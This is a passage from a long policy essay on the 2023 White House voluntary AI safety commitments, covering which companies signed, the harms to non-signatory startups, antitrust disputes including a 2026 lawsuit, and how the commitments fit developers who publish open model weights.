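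Better evidence may take years to appear. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House papers in January 2030, but a president may keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office.

### How did officials choose the companies?

The White House never published a rule for choosing companies, but officials twice gave reasons. In May, one said Mark Zuckerberg was absent from a White House AI meeting because it was for companies leading in AI, "especially on the consumer-facing product side", as Mollman (2023) reported in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited to its A.I. summit*. In September, a senior official told CNN (2023) that the July companies were those training large AI systems, while the second round was "a broader swath of the industry" that included firms selling to other businesses and firms doing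 creative work.

The first explanation fits the May guest list well. OpenAI had ChatGPT, Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google had Bard and Anthropic had Claude. Meta had no comparable chatbot. Its chief technology officer had said the company would bring generative AI to market by December, and an internal memo that Reuters obtained described the company's slow adoption of the hardware that AI needs.

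The September explanation is less convincing. Cohere and Stability AI were both training large AI systems in July, so they fit the official's description of the first round, but they had to wait for the second. They also fit the description of the second round, since Cohere mostly sold to businesses and Stability AI's best-known product made images. Because both companies fit both descriptions, the distinction cannot have determined which round they joined.

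The "frontier" label does not explain which companies the White House chose either. The July text named five examples of frontier models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The other three signatories, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, had no model on the list. Leadership in consumer products did not guarantee a place. Midjourney, a small company with one of the best-known image generators of 2023, never signed.

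Meta went from uninvited to signatory in eleven weeks, which shows how quickly the White House could change its mind about a company. Three days before the announcement, Meta released Llama 2, a set of language models that most businesses could download and use for free. The release made it much harder to argue that Meta was not a leader, but the company had probably joined the talks earlier, since the text was presumably close to final by then. No official has explained why the White House changed its mind.

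Meta also had advantages that a startup would have lacked. Clegg, who represented it at the White House on 21 July, had led a British political party and served as deputy prime minister, so the company had someone on staff who could find out which officials to contact.

### Who was missing?

Apple, IBM and Nvidia were the large companies whose absence in July drew the most comment. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, called Apple and Elon Musk's xAI "notably absent". AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* (2023) reported that it was "not clear why" Apple had not joined. Buchanan offered a partial explanation in June 2024, five weeks before Apple signed, saying the company had not historically done "these huge AI projects" but was now entering the field.

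Bender disliked the document's attention to self-replicating models, which she associated with hype about machines taking over the world. She suspected that IBM and Nvidia were absent in July because they did not play "that game" as much. Both companies signed in September, however, even though the text still asked signatories to look for self-replication where relevant.

xAI had an obvious excuse in July, because Musk had only just launched it, as The Washington Times (2023) noted. It had no model to test. By the time Apple signed a year later, xAI had released several models and still had not joined. Access was not the obstacle. Buchanan said that Musk had visited the White House for "a good conversation about the risks and the benefits" and that officials talked to him as they did to any other company. Whether Musk declined to sign or nobody asked him is unknown.

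A much larger group of smaller developers never signed, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that began as an online community of volunteers and has published its own language models since 2021. No university laboratory or non-profit research group signed.

Some of these developers may have asked to join and been refused, but the reports of the July announcement by O'Brien and Miller and by National Public Radio, and CNN's report of the September one, mention no such case. National Public Radio's report, published by Michigan Public as *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), quotes an official saying of other companies that "we welcome them choosing" to join, so the commitments seem to have been open to them.

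In practice, the way to sign was hard to find. Neither version of the text explains how a company could sign, whom it should contact or what it would have to show. A startup might not have known that it could apply, and one that was turned down would have had little reason to say so publicly. The lack of reported refusals therefore does not show that every company that wanted to sign could do so. Still, the evidence does not establish that smaller developers were "excluded" in the sense of barred. It better supports the complaint that most of them were not invited.

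### Hugging Face and the DEF CON test

The best available evidence of whom officials knew is a public test of AI models that the White House promoted in the same months. On 4 May, the day of the meeting with the four chief executives, the White House announced that leading AI developers would let the public evaluate their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the convention, hosted the test with several partners and with support from the White House science office.

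In August, 2,244 people tried to make the models misbehave, and exchanged more than 165,000 messages with them, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Meta and Cohere had joined since May. This is how the companies in the test compare with the signatories:

| Company | Part in the DEF CON test | Signed the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Supplied models; announced in May | July 2023 |
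| Microsoft | Took part; announced in May | July 2023 |
| Meta | Supplied a model; joined after May | July 2023 |
| Nvidia, Stability AI | Supplied models; announced in May | September 2023 |
| Cohere | Supplied a model; joined after May | September 2023 |
| Scale AI | Built the testing platform; announced in May | September 2023 |
| Hugging Face | Supplied a model; announced in May | Never |

All ten companies except Hugging Face eventually signed. Amazon and Inflection signed in July without supplying a model for the test, so companies did not have to take part in it to join the first round.

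By early May the White House was publicly praising Hugging Face, Stability AI, Nvidia and Scale AI for agreeing to the kind of outside testing that became the first commitment. It announced that commitment in July without any of these smaller companies, so their absence can't be explained by officials not having heard of them.

There may have been a practical reason to leave Hugging Face out. The commitments create continuing duties for a company's own major releases, while lending a model to a weekend contest is a single act. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and the July text did not specify what such a company would have to do. This argument became weaker in September, when the White House added a sentence about companies' different roles and accepted signatories such as Scale AI, which mostly prepares data. The commitments could probably have been made to fit Hugging Face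 too.

Hugging Face may also have chosen not to sign. Several of the commitments assume that a company keeps its models secret until it decides to release them, which is an awkward fit for a business built on sharing. The White House did not disclose whether it had asked the company to sign.

### Consultations and the closed-door complaint

The administration did talk to people outside the AI industry. Harris met consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders in July. Michigan Public mentions listening sessions with union and civil rights leaders about how AI affected their work. On the May press call, an official said that staff were in "constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden had questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings before signing the executive order.

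The White House said that Harris and the civil society leaders met "to discuss risks related to AI". It used the phrase "in developing these commitments" only for its consultations with twenty foreign governments, including Australia and the United Kingdom. Unions and civil rights groups may have commented on a draft, but the administration did not claim that they had.

Officials had time to consult governments including Chile, Kenya and New Zealand, so they could have consulted a few startups too. This also weakens the best excuse for keeping the group small, which is speed. ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023), a statement by two analysts at a technology policy think tank, praised the administration for working with industry because voluntary commitments can be written and revised much faster than laws.

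Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, made the best-known objection to the process. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she said in a statement that appears in the institute's *Top Tech Firms Commit to AI Safeguards Amid Fears Over Pace of Change*. Kak argued that negotiating in private had affected the contents of the commitments. She said the listed problems were "comfortable to business as usual", and that a wider public debate would have raised issues, such as competition, that companies would never volunteer to address because the answers might threaten their business models.

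The text supports Kak on competition, which none of the eight commitments addresses. Antitrust law is another possible reason for the omission. Rival companies may break it by agreeing on how they will compete, so competition was a poor subject for a joint pledge regardless of who took part. Kak's other example, discrimination, does appear in the commitments, but mostly as something to test for and research. She replied that plenty of research on bias already existed and that accountability was missing.

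National Public Radio interviewed two academics who had related complaints. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted to include more people "that don't have a profit motive". She said corporate leaders should take part but "should not be leading the conversation". Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, was worried about newer businesses. He said established firms could "game it to benefit them", while "the newcomers don't have a say".

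The administration publicised meetings with workers' representatives, civil rights groups, researchers and foreign governments, but none with small AI companies about the draft. A meeting with unions might have satisfied Ajunwa, but it would not have helped the newcomers Menaldo describes. Officials were meeting leading companies and representatives of the public, and smaller developers belonged to neither group.

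Some campaigners supported starting with the biggest companies. Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) applauded the administration for bringing "the largest AI companies together" around basic safeguards. For a group that wants to restrain large technology companies, a pledge by those companies alone is a reasonable first step. Leaving out a startup could even look like a favour to it, though whether it was one depends on how the commitments affected companies outside the deal.

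### How far does the second round answer the complaint?

The September round is the administration's best evidence against the charge that it dealt only with large companies, because it included the startups Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI. Stability AI was also known for open models and had released the weights of its image generator. Cohere is based in Toronto and Stability AI in London, which suggests that officials were not applying a strict nationality rule, even though they later described the signatories as American.

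This widened the membership less than one might expect from the number of new companies. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce were large, publicly traded corporations. The three startups had each raised at least $100 million. Cohere and Stability AI were smaller developers than Google or OpenAI, but no company that was small by ordinary standards took part.

The timing is a bigger problem, because by September the White House had settled the eight subjects, announced them with the president present and presented them to foreign governments as a possible basis for an international code. A newcomer could hardly have asked to add or remove a commitment. Six of the eight paragraphs did not change. The second group may have seen drafts before July, since officials refused on 20 July to confirm whether others would join, but none of its eight companies has described earlier talks.

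Even so, the second group signed a revised version of the first group's text. The changes to the scope clause and the new references to contracts and companies' roles point to some bargaining. The reference to contracts would have suited companies that sell software to other businesses, so one of them may have asked for it. Officials probably wanted the new scope clause, because it widened the signatories' duties. If this reading is correct, the second group got more flexible wording and in return accepted duties that covered more of their models.

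Cohere and Stability AI were also limited to negotiating their own commitments. The September text did not replace the July one for the first seven companies, whose non-binding pledges kept the wording they had agreed with the White House. Cohere and Stability AI had no opportunity to ask for anything from OpenAI or Google, such as access to what the leading firms learned about dangerous models, which might have been worth more to a smaller developer than a change to the scope clause.

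Taking part in negotiations can matter a great deal when a government relies on companies' consent. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that objections from some technology executives and a senior adviser to President Trump helped stop an AI order in May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it. In 2023, seven companies could object to the commitments before the text was public, and eight more could object to parts of it afterwards. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the thousands of developers who used their models had no recognised way to object at either stage.

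## How could a voluntary agreement harm companies that did not sign it?

A company that did not sign the commitments could release a powerful new model without outside testing or a public report, while Google and OpenAI had promised both. On its face, the agreement burdened the companies that signed and gave their competitors a small advantage. Anyone who argues that it harmed the companies that did not sign has to explain how one company's promise raises another company's costs or takes away its customers.

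The agreement could plausibly harm companies that did not sign it in four ways. Lawmakers could use the text as a draft for rules that every developer must follow. Buyers, insurers or courts could come to expect the same precautions from everyone. The signatories could write the industry's technical standards in a forum that they run. Customers could also take the president's endorsement as a sign that the signatories' products are safer.

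### Why would companies want regulation?

The suspicion that firms seek rules for their own advantage owes much to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation and that the rules operate "primarily for its benefit". Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their essay on the article that Stigler never used the phrase there.

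Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over entry by new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Because money attracts newcomers who then share it, an established industry often prefers limits on entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed any new trunk airlines when Stigler wrote.

George Stigler's most useful example for AI is truck regulation. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with railways. Across the states, the limits tended to be looser where the average rail journey was longer, since trucks were little threat to railways over long distances. But heavy trucks also damage roads, and states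 with better roads tended to allow heavier ones. The same rule can have a sound public purpose and help an incumbent, and this could be true of safety tests for AI models too.

Two parts of Stigler's theory fit the commitments badly. The theory rests on the state's power to coerce, which private firms lack and the commitments did not use, so a pledge is a weaker means of harming small firms than a law. Stigler also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Small refiners could complain to their representatives in Congress, but a startup had no similar influence over a text that officials were settling with seven companies.

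### How much must rivals' costs rise?

A dominant firm can profit from an expense that it also has to pay, if the expense hurts its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out the condition in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which accept that price and keep producing until another unit would cost more than it earns. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can then charge more for the same output.

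It gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, with the strategy's effect on customers' demand left out, the condition is:

ΔR ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)] > ΔA

ΔR is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔA is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and m is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity d measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises, and the elasticity s measures how sharply the small firms expand.

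Suppose the dominant firm has 70% of the market, d is 1 and s is 2. The divisor is then about 2.7, so if the rivals' cost rises by $1 a unit, the dominant firm can raise its price by about 38 cents. It gains only if its own average cost rises by less than that.

When customers buy less as prices rise, an incumbent gains only if its rivals' costs rise by a good deal more than its own, and the smaller the rivals are, the bigger the gap must be. The common summary of the theory, that rivals' costs need only rise by more than the incumbent's, is exactly right only if customers buy the same amount at any price. With 90% of the market, the firm in the example could raise its price by only about 17 cents, so a leader that already has nearly all the customers gains little by raising the costs of its few remaining competitors.

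The commitments alone fail this test because they raise only the signatories' costs. The result changes if a law later imposes the same terms on everyone. The signatories have already hired testers and written reports, so the law adds little to their costs, and they could profit from even a modest increase in their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman give a similar example, a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals but is "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

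Their model has a single dominant firm, but in 2023 the leading AI companies were competing fiercely with one another. Any company that lobbied for a burdensome law would have had to share the benefits with the other leaders.

### A startup's compliance bill

The formula is about marginal cost, but much of the cost of a safety programme is fixed. A company needs roughly the same team to test a model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, but it can make the business unprofitable. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average cost drives some small firms out and keeps others from entering. Hviid and Olczak later analysed fixed costs in *Raising rivals fixed costs* because the traditional theory had concentrated on variable costs.

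As a hypothetical example, suppose red-teaming, weight security, bug bounties and public reports together cost any developer $2 million a year, plus 0.1% of its budget because bigger companies have more to test and protect.

| | Startup | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Fixed cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost that grows with size | $10,000 | $10 million |
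| Total | $2.01 million | $12 million |
| Share of budget | 20.1% | 0.12% |

The large developer pays six times as much in dollars, but the startup spends a share of its budget about 170 times as large. A startup that has to spend a fifth of its money on compliance may have to drop a product or close. This conclusion depends on the fixed cost and the startup's size. If the fixed cost were $200,000, the same startup would pay about 2% of its budget. A startup with an annual budget of $100 million would also pay about 2%, even at the higher fixed cost. The startups in the second round had each raised at least $100 million in total, so we can learn little from them about how a ten-person company would cope.

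Drug approval and banking offer some evidence that the problem is real. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) presents both as examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large, established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm overall. An unequal burden is a reason to look for a cheaper or better-aimed rule, but it does not prove that the existing rule is a mistake.

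### The licensing proposals of 2023

Many of the warnings about startups in 2023 were about licensing. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission, which it can revoke, to build or release certain models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Later that month, Microsoft published a proposal for the government to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

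On the day of the White House announcement, Brad Smith repeated Microsoft's support for licensing and presented it as a step beyond the pledge. O'Brien and Miller reported the same day that "upstart competitors" were worried about this kind of regulation. They did not name any of these competitors or report that anyone expected the eight commitments themselves to push startups out.

Critics had already argued against AI licensing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, warned in a June 2023 essay that AI executives could end up with a government-protected cartel, safe from startups and open-source competitors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposed licensing. Both men were objecting to rules that would bind everyone, and Andreessen published his essay before the White House announced any commitments.

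Licensing is close to the kind of regulation Stigler described. Trucking companies needed a federal certificate before they could carry goods between states as common carriers. In the years before he wrote, they filed more than 5,000 applications a year, yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely. A licensing agency for AI could restrict entry in the same way, particularly if it took advice mainly from companies that already had licences.

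Supporters of licensing answered that only the most capable models would need a licence. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. Whether a threshold would protect them depends on where it is set and whether it moves, since the falling cost of training would bring more small developers over a fixed threshold every year.

### Could the pledge become law, or prevent it?

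Even without licensing, the commitments could have guided later legislation, as Morrison Foerster suggested. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, welcomed the effort to "form some of the architecture for regulatory guardrails". Legislators who wanted a bill to pass would have had good reason to start from terms the biggest companies had already accepted.

The harm to smaller developers would depend on which parts of the agreement legislators copied. A law with the July scope clause would have exempted any model weaker than the best on the market, and so nearly every startup. The September clause would have been much worse for startups as a law covering every company, because it applies whenever a company improves on its own best model. The critics therefore had a stronger argument against a law based on the September text than against one based on the July text, which was the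 version they were discussing.

Other people worried about the opposite, that the commitments would prevent a law. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* observed that companies could use the deal as a reason to "slow-walk harder-edged legislation", such as a bill on AI and biosecurity and the No Robot Bosses Act. A White House official replied that the commitments did not remove the need for legislation. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the deal would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

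Economic theory offers a basis for this worry too. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models it as a game in three stages. An industry first decides how far to cut its pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter law. Finally, the companies produce and sell under whatever rules apply. The companies can sometimes cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile. They don't need to make any cuts if organising is very hard for consumers, while the cuts needed to prevent a campaign may be too expensive if organising is very easy.

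Maxwell and colleagues supported the theory with data on seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. American releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The pattern suggests that companies reduce pollution when they fear regulation.

Experiments also suggest that modest promises can weaken demands for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voters, activists and government officials all became less keen on strict environmental rules when they learned of fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, whereas most AI developers had not signed anything in 2023.

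If the commitments delayed legislation, smaller developers probably gained, because they avoided a law that might have cost them a fifth of their budgets and had made no promises themselves. But Maxwell and colleagues' model does not establish this, because it assumes that all companies are identical and that their voluntary measures are binding, whereas AI companies differ and the commitments are not binding.

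Both predictions could be right, because a pledge can encourage some laws and discourage others. Axios listed several subjects that the companies had left out, including training data, payment to copyright holders and the effect of AI on jobs. Congress could have required the safety testing described in the pledge and ignored those subjects. Smaller developers would then have faced new testing costs, while the largest companies would have avoided rules that might have affected them most. Establishing whether any legislature copied the pledge would require examining the laws that followed.

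### What if customers and courts expect the same?

Customers can also hold a startup to a standard that no government has imposed. Suppose a bank wants to buy a chatbot, and its lawyers ask every supplier for an independent red-teaming report because OpenAI and Google have promised to produce them. The startup in the earlier example would have to spend $2.01 million a year on the full programme. If the bank's contract is worth $300,000 a year in profit, the startup would need seven such contracts to cover the cost. With fewer, it would be better off losing the bank to a larger supplier.

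An insurer could have a similar effect by charging more to cover a developer without a bug bounty. A signatory that supplies models or computing power to startups could also have this effect by writing some of its own promises into its contracts with them, though the commitments do not ask signatories to do this.

The commitments could also harm non-signers less directly, through the courts. Someone harmed by a chatbot might sue its developer for negligence and use the commitments as evidence of what a careful company does. American judges often consider common practice in an industry, but they do not have to follow it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most tugs did not yet carry them. A court could therefore demand more than the commitments contain, or decide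 that a small company with a weak model could reasonably do less.

The FTC is unlikely to help turn the commitments into a general standard. The evidence Nonnecke expected the agency to gain is about the signatories, and its easiest case would be against a company that broke a public promise. Signing was riskier in this respect, because the FTC could not bring that case against a startup that had made no promise.

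The commitments are vague, which makes them less useful as a standard. Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators and considerable judgement to grade the signatories. A bank's purchasing department is unlikely to do the same, and would probably ask for one or two familiar documents, such as a security certificate or a report on the model. Morrison Foerster suggested that the commitments might "set the tone", but this was only a prediction. A contract or an insurance questionnaire that quoted the commitments would be much better evidence that they were being used as a standard.

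### Who writes the tests?

The commitments left most technical questions open, so whoever answered them would have some power over everyone else. Seamans asked which outsiders would test the models, what criteria they would use to call a product safe and how long the testing would take. The length of testing matters a great deal to a young company, because a startup that spends $10 million a year spends $2.5 million during a three-month wait, more than the cost of the whole compliance programme in the example.

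One candidate for writing the tests was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien reported that its aims included identifying best practices for developing and releasing models, and enabling "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety", which is very close to writing the tests. The Forum was also the kind of body that the second commitment asked companies to join.

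Three signatories, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, were not founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, though Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At its launch, the Forum admitted only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, which excluded nearly all smaller developers. This restriction makes sense for a group that discusses the dangers of the most advanced systems, but it means that the people who design the tests all work for companies with large safety teams.

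A voluntary agreement can harm startups even if the companies that signed it don't intend to, because a company naturally proposes the methods it already uses. If the signatories all employ biologists to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a standard that requires this check costs them nothing extra. A startup without a biologist has to find and pay one. If it had helped write the standard, it might have suggested a cheaper automated test.

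A standard from the Forum has no legal force, so an outsider can ignore it until a legislature, an agency or a major customer adopts it. The Forum could harm smaller developers mainly by drafting standards that one of these then requires them to meet.

A voluntary agreement could also help companies that did not sign it. Nonnecke argued that AI companies often face the same weaknesses and that sharing information about these among companies, governments, researchers and the public would speed up safety work. If the Forum published good tests that anyone could use, and these cut the startup's fixed cost from $2 million to $500,000, compliance would take about 5% of its budget instead of 20%. The startup would benefit from research its biggest competitors had paid for. This depends on whether the members publish their methods, which the commitments allow but do not require.

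### The value of a presidential endorsement

Most customers cannot judge for themselves whether an AI model is safe, so they look for signs of quality, and a photograph of a company's chief executive with the president could easily be one. The seven signatories received this publicity in July 2023, while their smaller competitors did not. A cautious hospital or school might have preferred a signatory for that reason alone, even if a startup's product was just as safe.

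The White House did not base its endorsement on tests. According to Axios, it admitted that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, its science adviser, called this "a bad place to be in". Officials could not say when the companies would report on their progress or when anyone would check it. The government issued no safety mark or certificate for products. Buyers who knew all this would have learned little from a company's signature, and less informed buyers may never have heard of the commitments.

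Government certification of external testers would be more serious. Seamans asked whether the government would "certify" them. If only a few testers had official approval, large developers could book them months ahead and startups would have to wait. In 2023 this was only a question about how the commitments might work, but in 2026 smaller laboratories had a similar fear about "government-approved" models.

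Nobody in the July 2023 reports described a startup losing a sale because it had not signed. Such losses would be hard to detect because customers rarely explain why they did not buy something. A survey of business customers, or a comparison of similar companies that did and did not sign, could have tested for them. The endorsement would also have helped the startups that signed in September, so its effect would not have depended only on company size.

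### Is cooperation on safety an illegal agreement?

A related objection comes from antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to compete less. In 2023 the administration that secured the commitments was also investigating alleged antitrust or privacy abuses by some of the companies that had what Axios called "a seat at the table".

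The commitments carried a fairly low antitrust risk because the companies did not agree on prices, output or when to release their models. The riskiest part was information sharing. The White House had endorsed it, but encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known about and tolerated it.

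The issue became much more serious in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country.

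The subscribers claim that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to the companies deciding collectively to slow down, but not to each company deciding to do so by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, a phrase that critics of the 2023 negotiations could have used.

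The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026. The subscribers will probably have to show that the executives reached an agreement, because companies can lawfully express similar opinions in public. The suit does not concern the 2023 commitments, in which no company promised to slow down.

The suit also concerns harm to the four leaders' subscribers rather than to smaller developers. If the leaders really slowed down, their subscribers would get worse products, but a startup outside the agreement would have more time to catch up. Smaller developers have more to fear from an agreement on the terms of market access, such as a joint refusal to supply anyone who has not passed a particular test. An agreement to slow down would threaten them mainly if the leaders also persuaded the government to make everyone else slow down.

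That possibility is part of the dispute over an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

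Maxwell and colleagues, by contrast, favour letting an industry agree on voluntary restraint. In their model, companies that can coordinate can head off a law in more situations, and everyone may end up better off. But the companies in the model are identical, so it leaves out the harm that worries smaller developers, which is that other firms could put a small one at a disadvantage.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows this work or regulators need to give clearer guidance. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC were already revising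 their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. For smaller developers, useful guidance would cover who may attend safety talks and whether the companies must publish the standards they agree on.

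## What did the commitments mean for developers who publish their model weights?

After a developer publishes its model weights, it cannot suspend a user, repair someone else's copy or withdraw the model. Several of the commitments assume that a company keeps this kind of control. More money does not solve this problem, although a startup that runs its model on its own servers can meet most safety rules if it has enough money.

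Developers who publish their model weights otherwise have little in common. In 2023 they included Meta, the startup Stability AI and the volunteers of EleutherAI. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face helped to lead, had brought together more than a thousand researchers to train a language model called BLOOM. Meta could afford any safety programme the White House was likely to suggest, while a volunteer project might have no employees.

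### Can a company guard its weights and give them away?

The commitment on weight security covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it does not prevent open release, even though it looks like the biggest obstacle to it. A signatory has to protect a model within scope only until it decides to publish the weights. Meta could therefore sign three days after releasing Llama 2 without promising to handle its next release differently.

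The White House's fact sheet went slightly further than the commitments themselves, adding that the companies agreed weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The White House (2023) fact sheet for the second round includes the same passage. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this wording "a gaping hole", because a company could still choose to publish its weights, and less responsible people could then remove the model's safeguards.

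For *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, Kahn (2023) asked Meta how it reconciled the pledge with its support for open models. A spokesperson replied that wide access let an open community keep finding and fixing weaknesses, and that Meta's own experts and "select external partners" had tested Llama 2. Kahn expected the company to argue that it had "considered the security risks" of future releases as well. That condition would be easy to meet because the White House set no test for it.

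Meta had already lost control of one model. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to approved researchers, and the full model appeared online within days. Another such leak would not necessarily violate the pledge, although Kahn wrote that it clearly would. LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, so a leak of a similar model would have fallen outside the July scope clause. Even for models within scope, the companies promised to take precautions against unsanctioned release, so a leak would suggest, but not prove, that a company had broken its promise.

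The commitments are harder for a volunteer project to meet before it publishes its weights. A signatory must limit access to people "whose job function requires it" and look for insider threats. In a collaboration like BigScience, most participants worked for other institutions, and few had a job function in the project. Strict security preserves the option of not publishing if testers find something alarming, but it may otherwise seem pointless for weights that the project plans to publish next month.

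### The other commitments after a release

Red-teaming matters more for an open release because the developer must act on the results before publishing the weights, while a company that serves its model from its own computers can still add a filter after release. A useful test of an open model would also include a copy with its safeguards removed, which the commitments do not require. Tim Fist of CNAS explained that anyone with the weights can use fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, to bring back behaviour that the developer had suppressed. After Meta released Llama 2, an uncensored version of one of its variants appeared online within a day, according to Scharre.

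Rewards for reporting flaws can even do harm. Michael Depp, also at CNAS, noted that a company with a hosted model can fix a reported flaw for all its users at once. With an open model, each user has to patch their own copy, and a badly handled report may mainly alert attackers. A volunteer project may also have nobody to read the reports and no money for rewards. But outsiders can study an open model on their own machines without asking permission, and no company can close their accounts for doing so.

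The watermarking commitment assumes that the company controls the software that produces each image or recording. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model generates an image, a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave that program out. A developer can train the watermark into the model itself, but further training may weaken or remove it. The commitment covers content from a company's "publicly available systems", and it is unclear whether that includes downloaded copies of a model.

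Open models have also helped researchers invent safeguards. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) describes how University of Maryland researchers used OPT, a language model that Meta had released openly, to develop a popular method for watermarking AI-written text. Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, so he had an interest in the argument, but the example is a good one.

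Public reporting was the easiest commitment for open developers to meet. Delangue told Congress that Hugging Face's site hosted more than 250,000 model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and suitable uses. He also cited a Stanford University comparison that scored AI developers against the requirements of the EU's draft AI Act. BigScience was the only developer to score above 75%, while many others, including Anthropic, scored below 25%. A volunteer group might struggle to pay for the safety tests that a full report should cover, but publishing what it knows is close to its normal practice.

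An open developer can describe inappropriate uses in a report or forbid them in a licence, but it may not enforce the licence. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* found no public case in which Meta had enforced its terms for Llama. Meta did not answer questions about how often it enforced them.

The remaining commitments, to join a forum, research societal risks and support useful applications, depend much less on who holds the weights. But a forum's warnings about new ways to bypass safeguards are less useful to a developer that cannot update the copies it has already released.

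### Neutrality or a norm of secrecy?

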